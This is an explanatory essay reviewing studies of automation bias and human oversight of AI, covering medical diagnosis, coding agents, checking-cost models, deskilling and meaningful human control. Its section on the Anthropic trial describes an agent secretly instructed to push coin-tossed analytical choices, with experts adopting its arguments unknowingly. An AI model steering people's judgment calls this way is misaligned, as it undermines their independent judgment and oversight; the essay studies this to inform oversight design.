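Automated aids may harm very skilled people more than others. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without a tool that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. One plausible reason is that these readers could find cancers the tool missed, but were less inclined to look when an image was unmarked. Weaker readers would have missed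 those cancers anyway. Six people are too few to confirm the effect, but the result shows how an average over all professionals can hide harm to the best of them.

### Doctors with AI training

A more recent trial tested doctors who had already learned about the weaknesses of chatbots. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources.

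The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive the model's unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in then scored the doctors' reasoning on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
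|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the doctors in the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the raw 11.6-point gap in reasoning scores came entirely from the other three cases, where it would have been about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the remaining 30% were unaffected, the gap among those who consulted it was about 33 points.

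The trial clearly shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the training was worthless, because every participant had completed it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points as well, or they might have lost 30. Nor did any group work without AI, so some of the gap is the benefit of good advice that the second group missed on three cases. For a patient, what matters is whether a doctor with flawed advice does worse than the same doctor with no advice at all, and this design leaves that open. (A follow-up trial, which a later section covers, added a traffic-light warning.)

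*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, is similarly cautious. It concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with weak designs, and "does not establish how large or lasting such effects are". The review also covers a trial in which the problem seems to have been too little reliance. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access may have distrusted the model or not known what to ask it.

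So doctors can follow a chatbot when it is wrong and still fail to benefit from it when it is right. The two results come from different doctors and cases, but together they suggest that professionals are not simply too trusting.

The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues gave up an accurate estimate for wrong advice in about 7% of all cases. This rate is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results, which seem far worse, because the mammography figures cover only cases with a wrong suggestion.

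Seeing how a case turned out doesn't necessarily protect people from automation bias. In experiments from 2026, 223 people who described themselves as physicians stuck to an AI's classifications of patients even when the patients' outcomes contradicted those classifications. If the participants had taken in the outcomes, this is the strong form of automation bias. The experiments are weaker evidence about doctors than the trial in Pakistan, which required participants to be registered physicians.

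### An agent that takes sides

All of these studies used outputs that were either right or wrong. Much professional work involves choices with no single correct answer, such as what to measure or which method suits the data. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that experts still make these choices when they hand work to an AI agent. An agent here is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code.

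*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this assumption. The participants were 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing caused another. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an excitable but detailed article in the Chinese technology press, about 40% of members had enrolled, and the board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity.

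Each analyst had to make four choices to reach an estimate. For each analyst and choice, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favour. They gave the agent hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the best honest case for it. The agent was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin tosses.

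| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

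Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because a coin toss had determined that option, they would have chosen it 50% of the time without the agent's influence.

The paper's main statistic, the influence measure described earlier, was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This is the same finding as the 86%, on a different scale. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the agent's lean determined about 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same regardless of the lean, and about half of those happened to match it, which brings the total share of matching choices to 86%.

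Many of the analysts probably had no view to give up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, reports that the agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. But in 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading background material and writing a plan. After the agent argued against two parts of the plan, the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

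These 38 cases are the closest the trial comes to automation bias, because the analysts gave up their own judgment. They did not accept a wrong output, since both options were defensible, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. But they usually heard the case for only one option. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other, and it would have argued for that one just as readily if the coin had landed the other way.

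### From the choices to the recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned to favour expanding or ending the service, but this had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect on analysts' final recommendations. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the service. With around 25 people in each group, the difference is four or five analysts, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the agent's lean had no effect (p = 0.069). The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this is even less certain (p = 0.110).

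An agent can still have a large effect on the outcome even when its advice about the outcome itself has little effect. Each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Once the analysts had an estimate, it largely determined what they should recommend. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, the options the agent favored in the analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

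### Explaining a choice afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had made each choice, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

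Some of these omissions are innocent, because the questionnaire asked for reasons, and a person who finds an argument convincing can give it as a reason without naming its source. But a manager reading the explanations would still have seen sound reasons in the analyst's own name, with no way to tell that a coin toss was behind the choice. Confidence ratings would not have helped the manager either. On a scale from 0 to 100, analysts who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and the others averaged 73.

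People also fail to notice this kind of influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed the students'. Most students admitted that the price had affected them, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and their professional judgment.

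### How far the Anthropic trial reaches

The analysts were skilled, but not all were highly experienced. 新智元 reports that 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, and that all had passed a test of causal inference. KIberblick adds that nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less, and that the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. An experienced agricultural economist might have arrived with a firm view on yield per hectare and defended it.

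Among the 50 analysts, neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This is a weak test, because the analysts made only 200 choices in total and went against the agent on about 28 of them. A sample this small could miss even a fairly large effect of experience.

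The trial had other limitations. It used one task with made-up data, and no real cooperative was waiting for the result. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to argue for one side, whereas an ordinary agent might mention both options or ask which one the analyst prefers. No group got the same arguments from a human colleague, and analysts might defer just as often to an articulate colleague over an hour.

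However, ordinary agents are not neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Different teams using the same model could therefore make the same choices and take their agreement as confirmation. If 86% of analysts followed such a preference on each of four independent choices, about 55% would make the same four choices, compared with about 6% if everyone chose at random. The figure for ordinary use could well be lower, since an agent that only has a preference may argue for it less forcefully than one instructed to do so.

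The same trial gives a strong reason to use the agent anyway. Eleven more analysts did the task without AI, and reviewers who did not know which reports had involved AI checked everyone's work:

| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Reports with a serious error in method or code | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

If the two groups were alike, a gap in errors this wide would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But 新智元 reports that the eleven chose to work without AI, so they may have differed in skill or been less used to modern tools. Still, the gap is large enough that taking the agent away looks like a poor way to protect the analysts' independence.

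The evidence of such gains is much stronger in medicine. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per thousand women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Professionals can do better overall with AI and still be vulnerable to its errors.

The agent seems to have prevented mistakes while also making judgment calls, and the lack of mistakes makes those calls harder to notice. A reviewer who checks a report for errors will find fewer of them, and has no reason to object to a defensible choice. Turner (2026) similarly argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered.

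### A chatbot whose words doctors did not copy

A randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, however, found no detectable copying from the chatbot in physicians' notes. PreA interviews patients before they see a specialist and gives the specialist a report of what they said.

The physicians had advantages over the analysts. They met the patient after reading the report, so they could ask their own questions and check whether it was accurate. The report also summarized symptoms, which left them more to decide than an argument for one of two options would have.

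But copying is a narrow test of influence. A doctor can adopt a chatbot's mistaken idea and write it down in her own words, or leave a symptom out of her notes because the report left it out. Many of the analysts' answers would also have passed a strict test for copied text, since only some repeated the agent's arguments nearly verbatim. The trial is good evidence that doctors don't just paste a chatbot's report into the record, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a false statement in the report, because the researchers didn't plant any.

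### What experience reduces

Experience appears to reduce commission errors when a professional can recognise that an output is wrong. The mammography study shows this most clearly, and a small study of data work suggests how it happens. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science did the same hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

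Expertise can lead people to check more, but checking takes time that an employer may not want to allow. The study can't separate the effect of delegating from the effect of skill, because participants chose how much to delegate. Those who struggled with the subject may have delegated more, and might have made mistakes without the agent too.

Expertise works less well for checking a judgment call. A radiologist with decades of practice sees something in the image that doesn't fit the AI's suggested rating. But an analyst who examines the AI's case for measuring yield per hectare finds a good case, and her knowledge of statistics may even make her quicker to accept it. She needs the case for the other option, and she has to think to ask for it.

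The protection that experience does give may also fade. Sánchez describes a study of doctors whose clinics adopted AI for colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the adoption and 22.4% after it. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. If AI caused the drop, very experienced radiologists may resist automation bias because they spent years reading images without AI, and colleagues who train with a suggestion always on the screen may never develop that resistance.

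## Why do people stop checking?

Someone who knows enough to catch an AI's mistake still has to spend time looking for it. Sometimes checking isn't worth the time, and it is reasonable to accept an output unchecked. But people also misjudge how often an AI is wrong, and some of the checks they make could never have revealed the error.

### When a check is worth its cost

A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits checks an output only if

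$$p \times h \times L > c$$

A check is worth making when p × h × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, h is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI to fill in forms. A wrong form costs £400 to correct, and a check takes £8 of her time and finds 60% of errors. If 5% of the forms are wrong, a check saves £12 on average (0.05 × 0.6 × £400), which is more than it costs. If 2% are wrong, it saves only £4.80, which is less than it costs. She breaks even when about 3.3% are wrong.

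The answer changes if someone else bears most of the loss. If the bookkeeper would pay only a tenth of it, a check at a 5% error rate saves her £1.20 on average, and she has no selfish reason to spend £8 on it. She would start checking only if a third of the forms were wrong, though her employer would want her to check at a much lower error rate.

Counting accepted errors isn't enough to tell reasonable trust from automation bias. If 2% of 1,000 forms are wrong and the bookkeeper checks none, she saves £8,000 of her time and lets through about 12 errors she would have caught, which cost £4,800. Each of the 12 looks like overreliance, but her policy was sound. It is harder to defend skipping a check that would have saved more than it cost, or following the AI when the contrary evidence is already in view and takes almost no effort to read.

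People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment cited in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026). Users quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checks to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Shaw and Nave's finding that a combination of rewards and feedback helped participants reject wrong answers also fits, since a reward gives people more to lose from a mistake. The evidence that people make this trade-off is fairly good, but it doesn't show that they judge the effort and stakes correctly.

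### Trust after a run of right answers

The bookkeeper can't do the calculation properly without knowing p, and she usually has to guess it from experience. A few right answers are weak evidence. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, it will still get twenty answers in a row right about 36% of the time. Lijo gives the standard formula for what a clean record proves. After k checked outputs with no errors, one can be 95% confident only that

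$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

After 20 clean checks, this limit is 14%. The bookkeeper would need about 90 in a row to be confident that the error rate was below her break-even point of 3.3%.

Only outputs that she has checked count towards the 90. An error she never notices looks exactly like a right answer, so after a few successes she may check less, find fewer errors, and trust the AI even more. Users in *Looks Fine to Me* reported that repeated success made further checking seem less valuable, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. One said it "snapped me out of it" when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

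These are people's recollections, so they are only suggestive. Two experiments are also evidence that learned trust isn't the whole explanation. Students in Skitka's experiment followed the aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its reliability. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment treated later suggestions the same way whether or not the first three had been wrong.

Even an accurate average error rate can mislead, because errors cluster in unusual cases. Suppose 900 of the bookkeeper's 1,000 forms are routine and 1% of these are wrong, while 11% of the other 100 are wrong. Going by the overall error rate of 2%, she should check nothing. But checking an unusual form saves £26.40 on average, more than three times the cost of the check. She can act on this only if she can tell which forms are unusual, and the AI's answers may look as ordinary on those forms as on routine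 ones.

The share of errors a check catches, h, also varies. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand a rule. If the bookkeeper did no better, a check at a 5% error rate would save £6.20 and no longer be worth its cost. She would then have less reason to check for errors that are harder to spot.

### How long to look

Checks also vary in length. Lijo treats a check as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find one. Let L be the loss from an error that gets through and R the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds, both now in minutes. The check that minimises total time, including the time lost to errors, then lasts

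$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{p}{p^*} \qquad\text{where}\qquad p^* = \frac{\kappa}{L - R}$$

If p is below p\*, checking isn't worthwhile. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, which makes p\* about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the best check lasts about 12 minutes. If it is wrong in 2%, the best check lasts about four minutes. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error afterwards, because a sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking isn't worth the time. A better AI therefore saves this reviewer time without reducing the errors that get through, until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

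Overestimating the AI's accuracy does much more harm than underestimating it. In the same example, with an AI that is wrong in more than 8.5% of drafts, a reviewer who thinks it is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses about 34 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less accurate than it is loses only about seven minutes. The reviewer who trusts the AI too much also looks more productive to anyone who measures only the time spent.

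This is a model, and its precise results depend on the assumed shape of the search. Lijo tested the prediction about excessive trust on an AI reviewer that checked briefs drafted by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. Wrong figures then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. People may not respond the same way.

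### Does a better AI make people lazier?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an influential older experiment, tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. It begins with a model in which a person can either rely on the AI or spend a fixed amount of effort to find the right answer with certainty. The person always makes the effort and is always right if the AI is useless, and has no need to make it if the AI is perfect. Between these extremes, the person sometimes relies on the AI when it is wrong, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) similarly shows in theory that advice can worsen decisions if it arrives before people pay for information of their own.

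Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received recommendations from an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect, or they received none. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. These are the estimated results:

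| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recruiters' decisions that were right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score on a 1–10 scale that includes confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% accurate one, which is a clear difference. But they spent only about a second less than recruiters with no AI, which could easily be chance. So the worse AI seems to have made people work harder, and there is little sign that the better one made them work less. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application did not differ reliably either.

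The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in right decisions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5), and the gap on the ten-point scale is borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figures. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This difference in wording may have affected decisions more than the accuracy figures did.

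Collins's best objection is that the 85% accurate AI would have done better alone. Recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time, so their overrides did more harm than good. Even recruiters who had a perfect AI, and had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, got about 15% of decisions wrong by overriding it. These recruiters needed to know when to accept the AI's recommendation, and extra effort might only have led to more bad overrides.

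A more recent study, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, 2025), surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them, for example by setting clear goals or checking the AI's output against other sources. They reported it less often when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more often when they were more confident in their own. Their reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, low stakes and not knowing the subject well enough to improve on the AI's answer.

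The survey is good evidence that confidence in AI and less scrutiny go together, but weak evidence that one causes the other. People may trust the AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. The survey also didn't measure whether the outputs were right, so we can't tell how much of the reduced scrutiny was a mistake. People who had stopped checking without noticing could not have reported it.

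### When errors are rare

Rare errors are easy to miss even for people who are trying to find them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

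When targets are rare, people seem to give up sooner on a picture in which they have found nothing, because there is nearly always nothing to find. They also seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. In signal detection terms, later experiments mostly found a higher threshold (c) rather than a weaker ability to tell pictures with a target from those without one (d′). A reviewer who has doubts but seldom acts on them fits this pattern.

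The effect is well established for images, including medical ones. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of mammograms when the images were mixed into their routine work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when the same images appeared in a test in which half showed cancer. Checking a report for false claims is a different task, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. Still, the mammogram result is a reason to expect people to miss a larger share of AI errors at work than in experiments where half of the answers are wrong. They may miss an even larger share with a better AI, because its mistakes are rarer.

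A bookkeeper who skips a check to save time knows that she hasn't looked, whereas a reviewer affected by low prevalence has looked and may honestly report having checked. Warnings that are nearly always false alarms can cause a related problem, which a later section covers.

### Fluent wording and first answers

People often judge whether an answer needs checking by how it reads. This can work with human writers, because someone who doesn't understand a subject tends to write about it vaguely or clumsily. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so its style is weak evidence of accuracy. A reader who relies on style will set p too low and may never consider checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

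How much the wording itself reduces checking is less certain. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews reported high trust in its summaries without further checks. The paper suggests that fluency may be why, but does not test this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) provides a closer test by varying a chatbot's tone. People agreed more often with the warm version specifically when its information was wrong. Warmth is different from fluency, but the result supports the idea that manner can affect acceptance even when the facts do not.

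Seeing an answer first can also pull a person's own judgment towards it, even if they don't trust it, an effect called anchoring. People start from the first number or diagnosis they see, adjust away from it too little, and more easily think of evidence that fits it. A radiologist who first sees the answer "probably benign" may notice the benign features first and then reach the same conclusion.

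The clearest demonstrations use anchors that carry no information. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a criminal sentence, and the number they rolled influenced the sentence. Nobody expects dice to be informative about a case, so trust can't explain the result.

Anchoring is well supported in general, but it is hard to tell how much it contributes to automation bias. Unlike a random number, an AI's answer is usually evidence, so someone with no view of her own should move towards it. An experimenter could separate anchoring from this reasonable response by telling one group that a number on the screen was random and another that the same number came from an AI. Any extra movement in the second group would be due to what people believe about the AI.

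### Checking only what the AI put there

A reviewer can check every statement in an output and still miss what it leaves out. The woman with the boots could compare each sentence of the AI's summary with the shop's terms and find them all correct. But she would be checking only what the summary mentioned, so she would not discover the missing clause about worn shoes unless she also read the terms from beginning to end.

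*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study by Gu and colleagues in which 22 professional analysts first checked what the AI had done and, once something looked off, considered whether the result made sense. This order finds faulty steps efficiently, but a competent analysis of the wrong question might never look off. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers take similar shortcuts when they treat an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

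Participants in *The Decision to Verify* could use fact-checking tools, but some who trusted chatbots checked an answer by asking the same chatbot that had given it. Getting the same answer again is weak confirmation, because whatever caused a mistake the first time may cause it again.

Requarth argues that an AI can also change which questions seem worth asking. A scientist might reject every change a chatbot proposes to her grant application and still spend the afternoon on the weaknesses it mentioned. He cites a 2026 experiment in which people wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes shifted towards the suggestions, most didn't notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

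That experiment is good evidence that people's opinions can be influenced without their noticing, but it didn't test whether people overlooked errors. The best evidence for this mechanism remains the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, in which analysts seldom heard the case for the option the agent did not favour. How often a narrow check misses a serious problem in ordinary work is still mostly guesswork.

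### Losing the skill that checking needs

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with leaving people to handle what a machine can't. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, automating routine work takes away the practice people need to judge the exceptions. As people lose skill, they find less when they check, which lowers h in the formula, and each check takes longer, which raises c. Both changes give them even less reason to check.

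The best-known evidence that AI does this to doctors is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the fall in colonoscopy detection rates that Sánchez reviews. It followed 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years of experience, at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

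But the patients changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the additional patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so they can't tell whether the doctors were worse at spotting growths or just quicker.

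Another figure from the study weakens the case that doctors lost skill. In the later period, colonoscopies with AI found growths in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than the doctors had found without AI a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If the later patients had fewer growths, detection rates both with and without AI would be lower than expected.

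Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. Such a lapse of attention might be much easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

Newer evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 doctors in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. This is how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, over 5,013 colonoscopies:

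| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain of 4.4 points nearly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who had performed each colonoscopy, because the doctors with the lowest rates performed few of the colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at a single centre, also found no decline in detection during colonoscopies done without AI over nearly three years.

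The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends to a fall from about 28% to 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The AI had not helped them while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, so a doctor who had stopped looking for them would have scored as well as before. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that much of what AI adds is the detection of very small growths.

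## What does a person need in order to override well?

To override an AI well, a reviewer must be able to notice the error, judge it on grounds that don't come from the AI, act in time and have the decision stand. A skilled radiologist who checks every image can still fail to correct an AI's mistake if the hospital's software sends out the report before she has finished reading the scan. An override that meets all four conditions is meaningful, but it may not improve the result, because the reviewer can also replace right answers with wrong ones.

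### Control over a machine

The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, as *Meaningful human control* (2021) recounts. Many participants wanted humans to keep some control but disagreed about what would make it meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if their reasons had been different. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or operating it understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for what it does.

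According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system can track a person's immediate intentions perfectly and still miss the aims behind them. Suppose the woman with the boots asks an AI for a polite email to the shop. The AI writes one that offers to accept store credit, but she wanted her money back. If she checks only that the email is polite, she will find nothing wrong. To notice this kind of error, a reviewer has to compare the output with its purpose as well as the instruction.

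The tracing condition requires a responsible person, but that person need not be the reviewer. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that if a system's operator isn't at fault, responsibility may move to designers who failed to understand the system properly. A system could therefore meet both conditions if it responded to the right reasons and its designers understood it, even if the reviewer couldn't change anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described control over a whole system, so a reviewer's situation needs a narrower account.

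### The person at the screen

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system needs causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do), self-control (the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out), and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account a reviewer who lacks any of them is not morally responsible for failing to reduce the risk.

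Economists distinguish between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it. In a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, a manager who hasn't studied the options often does best to approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. The manager then has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) describes how the management scholar Nicolai Foss applied this distinction to AI agents in November 2026, with the agent in the subordinate's place. Foss cautions that AI agents don't have incentives in the usual sense. But the comparison mostly depends on who gathered and analysed the information, and that is now often the agent. *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who approves an AI's shortlist after the AI has settled which applicants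 deserve attention.

Foss writes that oversight needs expertise, independence of judgment and effective authority. The four conditions for a meaningful override combine his list with that of Sterz and colleagues:

| The reviewer can | Sterz and colleagues | Foss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Epistemic access, self-control | Expertise |
| Judge it on independent grounds | Epistemic access | Independence of judgment |
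| Act in time | Causal power, self-control | Effective authority (time) |
| Have the decision stand | Causal power | Effective authority (freedom from pressure to approve) |

Even a conscientious reviewer can fail the second condition. Foss argues that her review may add little if she adopts the AI's assumptions before she looks at the evidence. She can still read the AI's answer. The woman with the boots judges on independent grounds if she reads "sixty days" on the screen and then checks her receipt. But she gains no new grounds by asking two friends who both got their answer from the same AI.

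The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights emphasised independence in a report of September 2026. Crick (2026) adds in *Human rights in the loop* that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on an independent view in the time available. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of an override option that disappears after a split second.

They use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that makes no real difference, such as a broken stop button. Even a working button can be close to a pseudo-option. *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge* (Safahi, 2026) recalls payment reviewers who could stop a transaction on paper but not in practice. Their employer judged them by how fast the queue moved, every hold brought a complaint, and nobody thanked them for a stop that turned out to be right. One person's recollection can't show how common such workplaces are, but it suggests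 one reason why reviewer B, from the earlier example, rejected so few outputs. B may have had the same doubts as A but a manager who counted every rejection against B. Sterz and colleagues suspect that having to file a report after each override also discourages overrides, because reviewers may let an output through if they can't explain their doubts well.

Reviewers who have no real choice may also see their own part in the outcome differently. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight of AI, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. If people in that position also stop looking for errors, a failure of the fourth condition would undermine the first. This is a conjecture, because people who feel less knowledgeable don't necessarily check less.

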